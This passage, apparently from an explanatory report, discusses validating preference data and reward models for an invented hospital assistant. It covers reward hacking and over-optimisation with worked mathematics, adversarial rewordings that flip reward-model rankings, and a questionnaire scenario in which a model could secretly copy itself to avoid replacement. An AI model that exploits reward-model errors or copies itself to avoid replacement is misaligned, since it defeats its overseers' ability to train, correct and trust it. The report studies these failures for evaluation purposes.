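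### From choices on paper to real choices

All the tests so far compare a model's predictions with more answers to written scenarios. Health economists have used discrete choice experiments to study whether such answers predict what people do. Participants choose between hypothetical options that differ in a few features, such as a vaccine's effectiveness and side effects, and researchers fit a model to their choices. Al-Omari, Farhat and Ershaid (2022), in *Conjoint Analysis*, distinguish these stated preferences from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's real choices.

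Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, searched six databases and found 14 studies that compared predicted health choices with real ones. They pooled the ten that had results for individuals. The models correctly identified 89% of the people who took up a service or treatment (95% interval 77–95%) but only 52% of those who declined it (32–72%). An earlier review that pooled six studies found 88% for those who took it up and 34% for those who declined.

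The pooled figures hide large differences between studies. The counts that Zhang and colleagues extracted allow a comparison between each model and a simple rule that always predicts the more common outcome. Six of the twelve datasets are shown here:

| Real choice | People | Model correct | Simple rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza vaccination (2019 study) | 418 | 94% | 63% |
| Colorectal cancer screening (2019 study) | 406 | 97% | 92% |
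| Preventive tuberculosis treatment | 204 | 83% | 75% |
| Colorectal cancer screening (2022 study) | 568 | 90% | 92% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns | 247 | 80% | 84% |
| Heart health screening at a pharmacy | 133 | 43% | 71% |

The models did better than a rule that always predicts the more common outcome in six of the twelve datasets and worse in the other six. The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the real outcomes to determine which is more common, but the comparison still shows why accuracy alone can mislead. The 2022 screening model was right for 90% of people but identified only three of the 48 who did not take part.

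The four most accurate results all come from one Dutch research group. Without that group's three studies, the share of decliners correctly identified falls from 52% to 39%. One of the three, *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019), randomly assigned 1,200 respondents per medical condition to different question formats. Co-author Esther de Bekker-Grob says in *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), an announcement from the health economics society ISPOR, that discrete choice experiments can predict choices if the model allows for differences between respondents. Respondents' general attitude to the vaccination or screening and their experience with it helped explain those differences. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from knowing who already favoured vaccination rather than from the hypothetical choices.

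People choosing between written descriptions can also give too little weight to features that matter in real life. In a Dutch study of where patients go for surgery, the model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its high quality, but only 21.7% did. Most went somewhere nearby. Zhang and colleagues also point to emotion and the influence of family and doctors, which a short description leaves out.

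These studies mostly concern patients and the public. The exception in the review asked 41 people who appraise new medicines in Wales to make hypothetical decisions. Models based on their answers correctly predicted 25 of 39 real decisions (64%). The reported percentages are consistent with a 28 to 11 split between the two outcomes, and if that was the split, always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 72% of the time. One small study cannot show that experts' stated preferences predict their decisions poorly, but this one provides little evidence that they predict them well.

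There is little other evidence. Merlo, van Driel and Hall (2020), in *Systematic review and validity assessment of methods used in discrete choice experiments*, found 34 such experiments with primary care professionals, of which ten explicitly investigated validity of any kind. The review describes some checks against outside evidence, but these compared the results with expectations or with published surveys and trials, not with what the same professionals did at work. In 25 of the 34 experiments, respondents could not reject all the options. The invented hospital's clinicians face the same restriction, so the data cannot show when they would have sent neither draft.

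Some researchers use "external validity" for a much weaker check. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* (Brinkmann, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted uptake of cancer screening in Germany with what the same respondents said they intended to do, and found good agreement. Among respondents, 77% said they planned to take part and 39% planned a colonoscopy, but only about 27% of insured people in Germany have a screening colonoscopy within ten years.

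The same study shows why a test question with a known answer is useful. In one pair, one option was worse in every respect, and 476 of 1,142 respondents chose it. Brinkmann and colleagues could not explain this and analysed only the other 666. If the 476 were answering at random, about as many others would have picked the better option by luck and stayed in the analysis.

The invented hospital is better placed in one way, because its clinicians judge the actual text a patient would receive instead of predicting their own behaviour. But they still see only a description of the patient's situation, whereas a clinician at work might open the record or telephone. Ride, Goranitis and colleagues, in the *Supplementary material* to a reporting checklist, ask researchers to describe the real choice and decision-maker that a hypothetical choice stands for. The hospital could go further by taking 100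 old messages that its clinicians answered at work, hiding the answers, and having the same clinicians choose between an urgent and a routine draft for each. A mismatch would show where the written scenario leaves something out. It would not show which answer was better, since the original may have been written at the end of a long shift.

### From an AI system's answers to its behaviour

Developers also give the AI system itself written scenarios and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers do not justify broad claims about how AI agents behave. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, software that feeds it information and carries out its commands.

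They identify two assumptions behind such claims. The first is that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. The second, situation-generalisation, is that its behaviour in one real situation carries over to others. They object to situation-generalisation because a word like "safe" covers every situation in which someone might realistically use the agent and it could do harm. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave similarly on other roads. Nobody can assume this of a system with complex behaviour, and a few serious failures are enough to show that such a system is not safe. A tester would therefore need evidence from a wide variety of situations. They think the present evidence falls far short of this.

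Most of the paper concerns scaffolds. In its main example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to answer whether it would. An agent in that position would instead see a stream of lunch plans, office chat, documents and one cheerful email about an upgrade. It would have to work out that it was about to be replaced and what it could do about it. It would also act in many small steps, get feedback after each one, and might keep a memory of earlier steps.

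Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. They extend the argument to training, because developers usually train models on comparisons between two short replies. The invented hospital collected its data the same way. In one study they cite, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. They concede that this evidence is preliminary and that the question about scaffolds remains open.

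The best reply is that a test does not have to resemble the behaviour it predicts. Filling in a questionnaire about extraversion is nothing like going to a party, but psychologists can use it if the answers correlate with how people behave at parties. Much of the evidence about scaffolds shows that agents behave worse than chat models on average, but developers could still use questionnaires to find out which of two agents is safer if safer agents score better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept much of this. They grant that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat, and could be valid for agents if someone showed that the answers correlate with how agents behave.

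On this view, the hypothetical hospital can learn a lot from written scenarios as long as its assistant only answers messages. If the hospital later lets the assistant book appointments or request prescriptions, it has to test those actions separately.

The reply works less well against the argument about situations, because a correlation found in the tested situations may not hold in others, and rare failures matter most. Suppose the hospital samples 300 real messages at random and finds no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 dangerous answers among 10,000 messages a month. Realistic tests of agents face the same problem, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge. The hospital can claim less than general safety, such as a maximum failure rate for the kinds of messages it sampled.

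They also suggest checking a test on systems with known faults. The hospital could deliberately train a version of the assistant that gives adult doses for children and see whether the test detects the fault. The original 240 scenarios would not reveal it because they are all about adults.

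## Testing a reward model under new conditions and under optimisation

The invented hospital drew its held-out scenarios from the same collection as its training scenarios. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will work for patients who write differently or for drafts from another source. It is even weaker evidence that the model will work on the replies an assistant produces once it is trained to get high scores. To test the model under these conditions, the hospital can change the topic, the wording, the kind of reply and the stated preference one at a time. It can then optimise an assistant against the reward model and ask clinicians to judge the assistant's replies.

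### Changing one condition at a time

Each test starts from pairs of drafts that the clinicians have already judged. The examples in this table are invented.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The length and style of the drafts | A question about a child's fever replaces one about an adult's |
| Wording | The meaning | "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" becomes "on bp meds, ibuprofen ok?" |
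| Kind of reply | The message | A different language model writes both drafts |
| Stated preference | Both drafts | The patient adds "Please keep it short, I'm reading this to my mother" |

Three of the four tests need new judgments from clinicians, because which draft is better may change. For the wording test, clinicians only need to check that the new version means the same as the old one.

The hospital should compare overall accuracy and also count how many individual rankings change. Suppose the reward model ranks 150 of 200 pairs correctly. After rewording, it gets 24 of those wrong and 20 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy falls only from 75% to 73%, but it has changed its ranking on 44 pairs, or 22%, even though only the wording changed.

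### New topics

Early tests on new topics were encouraging. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing one set of instructions for training with a different set for testing. A reward model based on the open language model LLaMA-30B, trained to judge answers to Python programming problems, picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

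The same models did much worse on examples designed to expose shortcuts. In one set, the instruction forbids something but mentions a reward, such as $100, for doing it anyway, and the reward models often scored the disobedient answer higher. Clymer and colleagues compared the models with a rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable to the original language model. Across the test examples, the LLaMA-30B reward model chose the same answer as this rule 70% of the time and the correct answer only 66%. Larger models did better on distant topics but, on average, no better on the examples designed to expose shortcuts.

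A test on a distant topic can be easy if the same shortcuts still work there. The hospital's test should therefore include some messages about children for which the shorter or less reassuring draft is the right one. The percentages are out of date, since the language models are from 2023.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy a reward model can lose even when the general aim stays the same. Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a small model on half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. Researchers use this method, called weak-to-strong training, to study what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. Le and colleagues then tested the larger model on the original dataset and on the other two in its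 category.

These are the accuracies for models from the Llama family trained on a dataset called HelpSteer3:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| The same, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

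Even with the original labels, the large model scored 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3. About seven of those points arise because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, as a large model trained directly on it reached only 72.6%. The other 12 or so come from training the model on a different dataset from the one it was tested on.

Improvements on one dataset also did not reliably carry over to another. In the harmlessness category, a large Llama model beat its small teacher by 3.1 points on the dataset they had both learned from, but only matched it on another dataset, RAIL. A hospital that tested only on its own scenarios would not have discovered that the improvement failed to carry over.

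Anchoring is the remedy that Le and colleagues propose. They suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general knowledge that the language model already had. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model and add a penalty to the training objective:

loss = error in predicting preferences + λ × distance from the frozen copy

The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' internal representations of the replies, and λ sets the weight of this distance. A small penalty worked best, because a large one stopped the model from learning the preferences. Anchoring came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods, and added about 14% to training time in the measured run.

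Anchoring did not always help. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 0.3 points above its teacher on that dataset and 4.7 above it on UltraFeedback, but 2.6 below it on Anthropic Helpful. Anchoring also removes most of the loss from using a weak teacher's labels, but that loss is smaller than the one from changing datasets. Averaged over all the transfers, changing datasets lowered scores by 5.2 points even with the original labels. Using a weak teacher's labels lowered them by another 1.2 points without anchoring and 0.2 with it.

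Le and colleagues cannot say what caused the 5.2-point difference, because their datasets differ in several ways at once. Messages average 565 tokens (words or parts of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred replies average 389 and 56. The people or models that supplied the labels also followed different instructions. The hospital should therefore change one condition at a time. If its reward model fails on messages that are about children, come from another clinic and use drafts by another language model, the hospital won't know which kind of data to collect next.

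### New kinds of reply

A reward model may recognise who wrote a reply instead of judging whether it is good. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a model's success on each pair of replies depends on having seen that pair in training. They trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. For each pair they calculated

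memorisation = average probability of the correct choice when the pair is in training − average probability when it is not

If the reward model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.4 when trained without it, memorisation is 0.5. A value near zero means that training on the pair made little difference, which can happen when the model already ranks the two replies correctly without that training or still ranks them wrongly after it.

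Verhoeven and colleagues used two sets of human preferences, PRISM and Community. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 users, with replies by 21 language models. Community has about 137,000 pairs from 770 users. The researchers then looked for features of the replies, the users and the datasets that predict memorisation.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor apart from the strength of the user's preference was which language model had written each reply. Users liked some language models better than others, and the reward models picked up the style of the favourites. They did badly on new pairs in which the user had preferred a reply from a usually unpopular language model. In Community, where all the replies to a message came from the same language model, memorisation was unusually high for people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment,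 and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned something specific to that round.

The models also relied too much on simple signs of quality, such as length and compliance with the request. They could predict from other pairs that a long, compliant reply would win, but they had to memorise the cases where a user preferred a short reply or a refusal. Most surprisingly, a large gap between the users' scores for two replies was the best predictor of success in training but a poor predictor of success on new pairs, although one might expect a model to rank obvious pairs by general rules and memorise only the close calls. The standard training objective may explain this, since a model can reduce its loss by becoming more confident about pairs it already ranks correctly.

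These are associations, and no one altered the replies to test whether they are causal. Each pair was missing from only five subsets, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy. The main experiments used a small language model with about a billion parameters, but a scaled-down version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

The hospital can check for both shortcuts with little effort. Suppose two language models wrote its drafts, and the clinicians preferred the first model's draft in 70% of the pairs that contained one from each. A rule that always picks the first model's draft would score 70% on those pairs without using any of their medical content. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest keeping whole groups of users or whole language models out of training. The hospital could do this by training on drafts from two language models and testing on drafts from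 a third.

It should also calculate how often the longer draft wins. Le and colleagues report that the longer reply was preferred in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful but only 34% in RAIL, so a preference for length that helps on one dataset would hurt on the other. Length cannot explain every failure, though, because transfer was also poor between Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3, where the longer reply was preferred in a similar share of pairs (56%).

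### The same replies for a different reader

The better of two replies can depend on what the person asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models' scores reflect this. Its benchmark has 1,097 tasks from chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four replies that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another language model then read all four and wrote a request for each that made it the right reply. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for the precise legal meaning, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

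The design keeps the same four replies and changes only the request, so a reward model that simply prefers polished or detailed replies will be right for one request and wrong for the other three. Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 70.0% for picking the right reply over a wrong one (guessing would give 50%) and 49.3% for picking the right reply from all four (guessing would give 25%).

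The second measure matters more if the hospital plans to generate four drafts and send the one with the highest score, because the right draft then has to outscore all three others. If the three comparisons were independent and each was correct 70% of the time, all three would be correct only 34% of the time. The actual figure is about 49%, which implies that the models' errors cluster on certain requests.

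The top model did worst on reasoning tasks, with 65.9% accuracy on pairs. Zhou and Li had checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the replies differed only in style, and the low accuracy is not evidence that the model scores wrong answers higher. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can follow a stated wish about style, which matters to the hospital when a patient asks for plain language. It does not test whether the model can identify the correct dose, or whether it can infer what a patient wants when the message contains no hint. Models fitted to individual users address that last problem differently.

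### Small changes of wording

Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every request and counted how often a reward model put the four replies in the same order for all three versions. The model that was best on pairs did so 58.0% of the time. The measure is strict because swapping the two worst replies counts as a failure, even though it would not affect which draft the hospital sends.

Consistency is of little use without accuracy. When the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked all four replies together, it ordered 67.8% of pairs correctly but gave the same order for all three versions only 10.1% of the time. When it scored each reply separately, consistency rose to 42.3% but accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to guessing. Ties counted as errors, which lowers the accuracy figure somewhat. The hospital should therefore report both accuracy and consistency.

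Ordinary paraphrases test a reward model under normal variation, while *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests the worst case. Its procedure starts with pairs of answers that a reward model ranks correctly, then repeatedly rewords both answers until the ranking flips or it reaches a limit. Depending on the reward model, this reversed 31% to 53% of the correct rankings on human judgments about harmlessness and 28% to 64% on questions with factual answers.

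Patients would not encounter these rates by chance, because a search produced the wordings. The rates are more relevant to training, where a learning algorithm also searches for whatever raises the score.

In a second test, the study added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one, which reversed between 27% and 76% of the correct rankings on the harmlessness data. That result is harder to interpret, because a sensible reader with no other way to check an answer might take into account a warning that it may be misleading.

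*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also describes a detector that examines a reward model's internal activity for signs of manipulated wording. For one reward model, the detector separated altered pairs from unaltered ones with 94.6% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording. A safeguard can thus have the same weakness as the reward model it protects, so the hospital should test the safeguard on alterations that its developers did not use.

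### What data from non-experts can show

None of these five studies measures how well a reward model trained on an expert panel's preferences carries over to new conditions. Ordinary users supplied the preferences in PRISM and Community. Language models wrote both the requests and the replies in RMGAP. ChatGPT wrote at least part of most of the GENIES datasets. Le and colleagues do not separate expert judgments from the rest in any of their six datasets, and GPT-4 supplied the labels in one of them, UltraFeedback. The study of wording used human judgments of harmlessness and an automatic comparison with reference answers.

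The causes of failure probably carry over to expert data better than the percentages do. A reward model is trained only on the text and which reply was preferred. If clinicians' preferred drafts tend to be longer or to come from one language model, the reward model can learn that shortcut just as it would from anyone else's choices. The risk is higher for the hospital because it has only 240 pairs of drafts, and more shortcuts will fit a small set by chance.

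Expert judgments could also reduce the problem. Clinicians who check the dose will sometimes choose a short, blunt draft over a long, friendly one with an error, and each such choice weakens the link between length and winning. The hospital can check in its own data whether this happens often enough. It cannot use the 12-point loss on Anthropic Helpful, or any other figure above, as a forecast for its clinicians.

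### How optimisation magnifies a rare error

In all the tests so far, someone else chose the replies, whereas during training the assistant chooses them. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to work in the worst case as well as on average, because the assistant may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

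The coverage coefficient C limits how much damage a known error can do. It is the largest ratio between how often the trained assistant produces a reply and how often that reply appears in the preference data:

C = max π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here x is a message, y is a reply, π is the probability that the trained assistant writes y, and μ is the probability that y appears in the data. If e is the reward model's error on a reply, the mean squared error under the trained assistant is the sum of π × e² over all replies. Since π is never more than C × μ, that sum is at most C times the sum of μ × e². Therefore

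mean squared error under the trained assistant ≤ C × mean squared error in the data

Suppose that purely sympathetic replies make up 1% of the hospital's drafts. The reward model's scores are off by one point for these replies and perfect for all others, so its mean squared error in the data is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. Training then raises the share of purely sympathetic replies to 50%. If the mix of replies within each type stays the same, C is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and the error rises from 0.01 to 0.5, which is exactly the limit.

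The reward model does not change. If it scores a reply one point too high, it predicts that the reply will be preferred 73% of the time over an equally good one. But a held-out test with 60 scenarios would contain only about one purely sympathetic draft among its 120 drafts, so the hospital could easily miss the error.

Clinicians' choices show only differences between scores, but the same limit applies to errors in those differences, as long as both replies answer the same message. The limit also assumes that the mix of messages stays the same, so the error can also grow if patients start to ask about new subjects. If the assistant writes something that could never have appeared in the data, C is infinite and the formula sets no limit on the error.

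The coefficient C helps in choosing how hard to optimise. Suppose the hospital sends the highest-scoring of four drafts from the unchanged assistant. A reply can be sent only if it is one of the four, so this selection can at most quadruple its probability. If the preference data came from the same assistant, C is at most 4, and the error in the example could not exceed 0.04. Collecting more data can also lower C. If clinicians judged enough purely sympathetic replies to make them 25% of the data, C would fall from 50 to 2 for an assistant that sends such replies half the time.

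Almost every reply is unique, so measuring C for individual texts is impractical and the hospital has to sort replies into types. A type that looks well covered may still contain an unusual subtype that the assistant has found. C also describes only the worst type. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, instead use the average ratio over the trained system's replies. In the example this is about 25, because half of the replies have a ratio of 50 and half a ratio of about 0.5.

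### Why some training methods need less coverage

Developers can also train an assistant on preferences without building a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the assistant so that preferred replies become more probable, relative to its starting version, than rejected ones. With π₀ for the starting assistant's probabilities, it replaces the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with

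β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

where β is a constant that the developer chooses. Only replies that appear in the data enter this formula. The following invented example, with β = 1, shows why that can be a problem. Nine of the twelve clinicians preferred draft A to draft B, and nobody saw reply C, which is all sympathy.

| Reply | Starting assistant | First trained version | Second trained version |
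|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 75% | 3% |
| B | 49.95% | 25% | 1% |
| C | 0.1% | 0% | 96% |

Both trained versions write A three times as often as B, which matches the clinicians' nine-to-three split. They therefore have the same DPO loss, even though the second version nearly always writes a reply that no clinician has judged.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback distinguishes the two versions because it subtracts a penalty from the assistant's score for drifting from the starting version. The drift is measured by the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over replies that the current assistant writes. It is about 0.13 for the first version and 6.5 for the second. If A scores 1.1 and B scores 0, the second version would have the higher score after the penalty only if the reward model scored C above 7.4.

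Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can guarantee a good result only under global coverage, which means that C stays below some limit for every system that training could produce. Methods that sample from the current model and penalise drift need only local coverage, where the limit has to hold only for systems that have drifted no more than a certain amount from the starting one.

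The theorem assumes that

- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A
- the true scores have a maximum size
- the system chooses each reply as a whole, so the theory treats it as one decision
- the replies in the data come from the starting system

Global coverage is an extreme requirement for a language model. The starting system must give every possible reply a probability of at least 1/C, so C must be at least the number of possible replies. DPO often works in practice anyway. Training a language model on one reply also changes the probabilities of similar replies, and Song and colleagues show that this can lead DPO to good replies missing from the data. Their result therefore rules out a guarantee of success from the data alone, but it doesn't imply that DPO will usually fail.

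Penalising drift does not remove the danger either, because drift is an average and can stay small while one reply becomes much more common. With an average drift below 0.5, a reply that now appears 10% of the time could have become almost 150 times as common. Local coverage has to rule out such cases by assumption.

The strength of the penalty matters too. Huang and colleagues use a standard result that the best system under a drift penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

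π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the score and β is now the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 3, while A still scores 1.1 and B scores 0. With β = 1, the trained assistant would write C about 1% of the time. With β = 0.25, it would write C about 80% of the time. If all scores lie between 0 and R, no reply can become more than exp(R/β) times as common as before. That limit is about 20 for the stronger penalty and more than 160,000 for the weaker one, which is no protection at all.

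Song and colleagues also tried a compromise that keeps DPO's objective but adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, calculated from new replies that need no human labels. On a summarisation task, this method beat plain DPO in comparisons judged by GPT-4 and drifted less. Developers who prefer DPO because it needs less computation could use it as a partial safeguard, although the test involved no expert judges.

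### Having experts judge the optimised assistant

The theory shows how a reward model's errors can grow, but only people can show whether they did. The hospital should save several versions of the assistant as it increases the amount of optimisation. Each version answers the same 100 new messages, and clinicians compare its replies with the starting assistant's without knowing which is which. The results could look like this (the figures are invented):

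| Version | Average gain in score | Wins that the gain implies | Wins according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four drafts | 0.6 | 65% | 63% |
| Light training | 1.2 | 77% | 68% |
| Moderate training | 2.0 | 88% | 61% |
| Heavy training | 3.0 | 95% | 44% |

The third column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the average gain, as if every message gained equally. The reward model's score rises throughout, while the clinicians' approval peaks and then drops below 50%, so the heavily trained assistant is probably no better than the one the hospital started with. With 100 messages, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the hospital could tell that heavy training went too far, but not whether light training beats best of four.

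Clinicians should also be able to reject both replies and write down what is wrong. The win rate could be 68% even if a few replies leave out the instruction to call an ambulance. The 100 messages should therefore include extra emergencies, and the hospital should report the results for these separately from the average.

None of the four 2026 studies trains an assistant against its reward models and asks people to judge the result. Zhou and Li acknowledge that higher accuracy on a benchmark may not produce a better assistant. Le and colleagues come closest by having reward models choose the best of four answers on UltraFeedback. Averaged over three training datasets, models with anchoring picked the top answer 2.2 points more often than those without it. But choosing among four existing answers is very mild optimisation, and the labels came from GPT-4. Verhoeven and colleagues list habits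 of public chatbots that are consistent with over-optimisation, such as wordiness and excessive agreement with the user, but say the source of these habits is still unclear.

The mathematics and the shortcuts that researchers have found in reward models are good reasons to expect over-optimisation with expert data, and therefore to run this test. But they don't show how long a system can be trained against a particular reward model before its decisions start to get worse, so the hospital has to find that point for its own model.

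The clinicians' judgments can then improve the reward model, because they concern replies the assistant has learned to write. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a drift penalty, a system close to the best achievable one also covers the best system's replies. Judging a good assistant's replies is therefore an efficient way to learn about a better assistant's replies. The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. For a system that falls short of the best by a tenth of β, the upper bound on the average coverage coefficient is about 7 when R/β is 2 and about 300 when it is 4. After retraining, the hospital needs to repeat the test on messages it has not used before, since the new assistant may exploit a different mistake in the reward model.

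## Comparing the experts' preferences with those of the people affected

Clinicians have made the final judgment in every test of the invented hospital's assistant so far. They usually know better than patients what a reply will lead to, but patients have to live with the result. To decide when to rely on the clinicians, the hospital has to separate their predictions of what a reply will lead to from their judgments of how good that result would be.

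### Predictions and weights

A clinician who prefers one draft has predicted its consequences, such as how likely a stroke is if the patient stops an anticoagulant. The clinician has also judged how much those consequences matter, such as how much inconvenience is worth accepting to make a stroke less likely. The recorded choice does not show whether the prediction or the judgment produced it.

Developers can collect experts' ratings of specific qualities as well as their choices. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 choices between AI answers and separately scored answers for qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. The paper concludes that such choices are a poor proxy for clinical safety. An expert's preference can therefore be a poor guide even to that expert's own view of the risks.

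Experts have a strong claim to authority over predictions such as the risk of a bleed, which few patients can estimate. But patients know better whether they understand a reply and whether they will follow it, and they may know better what it is like to live with a condition. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 German physicians, one of whom warned that many healthy people cannot imagine living with a disability, while people who have one often report a good quality of life.

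Experts have seen what happens to people who choose badly, which is the argument for letting them set the weights as well as make the predictions. A patient who has never seen a stroke may give it too little weight. But describing what a stroke is like is part of prediction, and a clinician can do that for the patient. Once the patient understands, the clinician's experience is no longer a reason to use the clinician's weights instead of the patient's. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that there is often no medically superior option, so the choice depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits. Some physicians in the German survey went further and defended a patient's right to decide irrationally.

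Patients have less claim to decide by their own preferences alone when the decision can also harm other people. If the assistant sends every worried patient to the emergency department, sicker people wait longer. The people affected then include some who never wrote to the assistant, so the decision cannot rest only on how one patient weighs the risks and benefits.

### How weights change the choice

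In this invented example, clinicians give safety a weight of 0.8 and convenience 0.2, while patients give them 0.4 and 0.6. Reply A asks the patient to come in for a blood test before changing a tablet, and scores 0.9 on safety and 0.3 on convenience. Reply B arranges a telephone call for the next day, and scores 0.7 on safety and 0.8 on convenience. Both groups accept these scores.

| Reply | Value to clinicians | Value to patients |
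|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 |
| B | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76 |

Clinicians prefer reply A and patients prefer reply B, although they agree about the facts. Reply A scores 0.2 higher than B on safety and 0.5 lower on convenience, so it is better only for someone whose weight on safety is above 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.71.

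Many scenarios would not reveal this difference. If A scored 0.9 and 0.8 and B scored 0.7 and 0.3, everyone would choose A because it is better on both counts. The groups may also agree when there is a trade-off. If A gained 0.4 in safety and lost 0.1 in convenience, the threshold would be 0.2 and both groups would still choose A. They choose differently only when the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.8. If 10 scenarios out of 100 are like that, the groups agree on 90%, and the hospital may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need to ask patients.

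A patient can also choose B because they predict a different outcome than the clinicians do. Someone who shares the clinicians' weights but thinks A scores only 0.8 on safety would value A at 0.70, just below B's 0.72. Better information could change that person's choice, but not the choice of someone who cares more about convenience. The hospital should therefore ask people what they expect to happen as well as which reply they prefer.

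Easy scenarios have hidden differences in real research too. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients what they would want after a stroke, and asked each patient's surrogate, the person who would decide for them, to predict the answers. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always answered yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha is 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Patients were most divided over whether to join a type of clinical trial, and in that scenario agreement was about 49% and kappa was −0.02.

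### Clinicians and patients judging the same answers

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, took 4,257 records of cancer patients' written consultations with oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients then judged both sets of answers without being told who had written them. Both panels scored empathy on the same five-point scale. These are the shares of answers that received one of the top two scores:

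| Type of question | Judges | Physicians' answers | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or tests | Oncologists | 6.4% | 76.2% |
| Explaining symptoms or tests | Patients | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 70.3% | 16.9% |

The oncologists rated the chatbot's replies as more empathetic than their colleagues' replies, but the patients rated them as less empathetic. Whether a reply feels caring to patients depends on the patients, so the disagreement looks more like a wrong prediction by the oncologists than a difference in priorities. A reward model trained on the oncologists' empathy scores would have given higher scores to replies that patients found colder.

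Oncologists and patients also judged answers about treatment decisions differently. The oncologists rated 96.9% of the chatbot's answers fully accurate, close to the 98.0% for physicians' answers. But patients found only 50.7% of the chatbot's answers at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93.3% of the physicians' answers. On questions about symptoms and tests, patients trusted the chatbot and the physicians about equally.

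The patient panel was small, though, and consisted of volunteers who had already exchanged messages with oncologists. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the results are weak evidence of how patients would judge a current one.

In another study, the expert and the patients both tended to favour the AI's answers. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery. An expert who did not know who had written each answer found those by GPT-4o and by two specialists similarly accurate, but gave GPT-4o's the top score for quality more often on easy and medium questions. Patients preferred GPT-4o's answers 64.9% of the time and the specialists' 18.5% of the time. They apparently saw the answers after the expert had corrected 13 of GPT-4o's, including one that could have been dangerous,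 so their preference is evidence for a chatbot with a clinician checking its answers.

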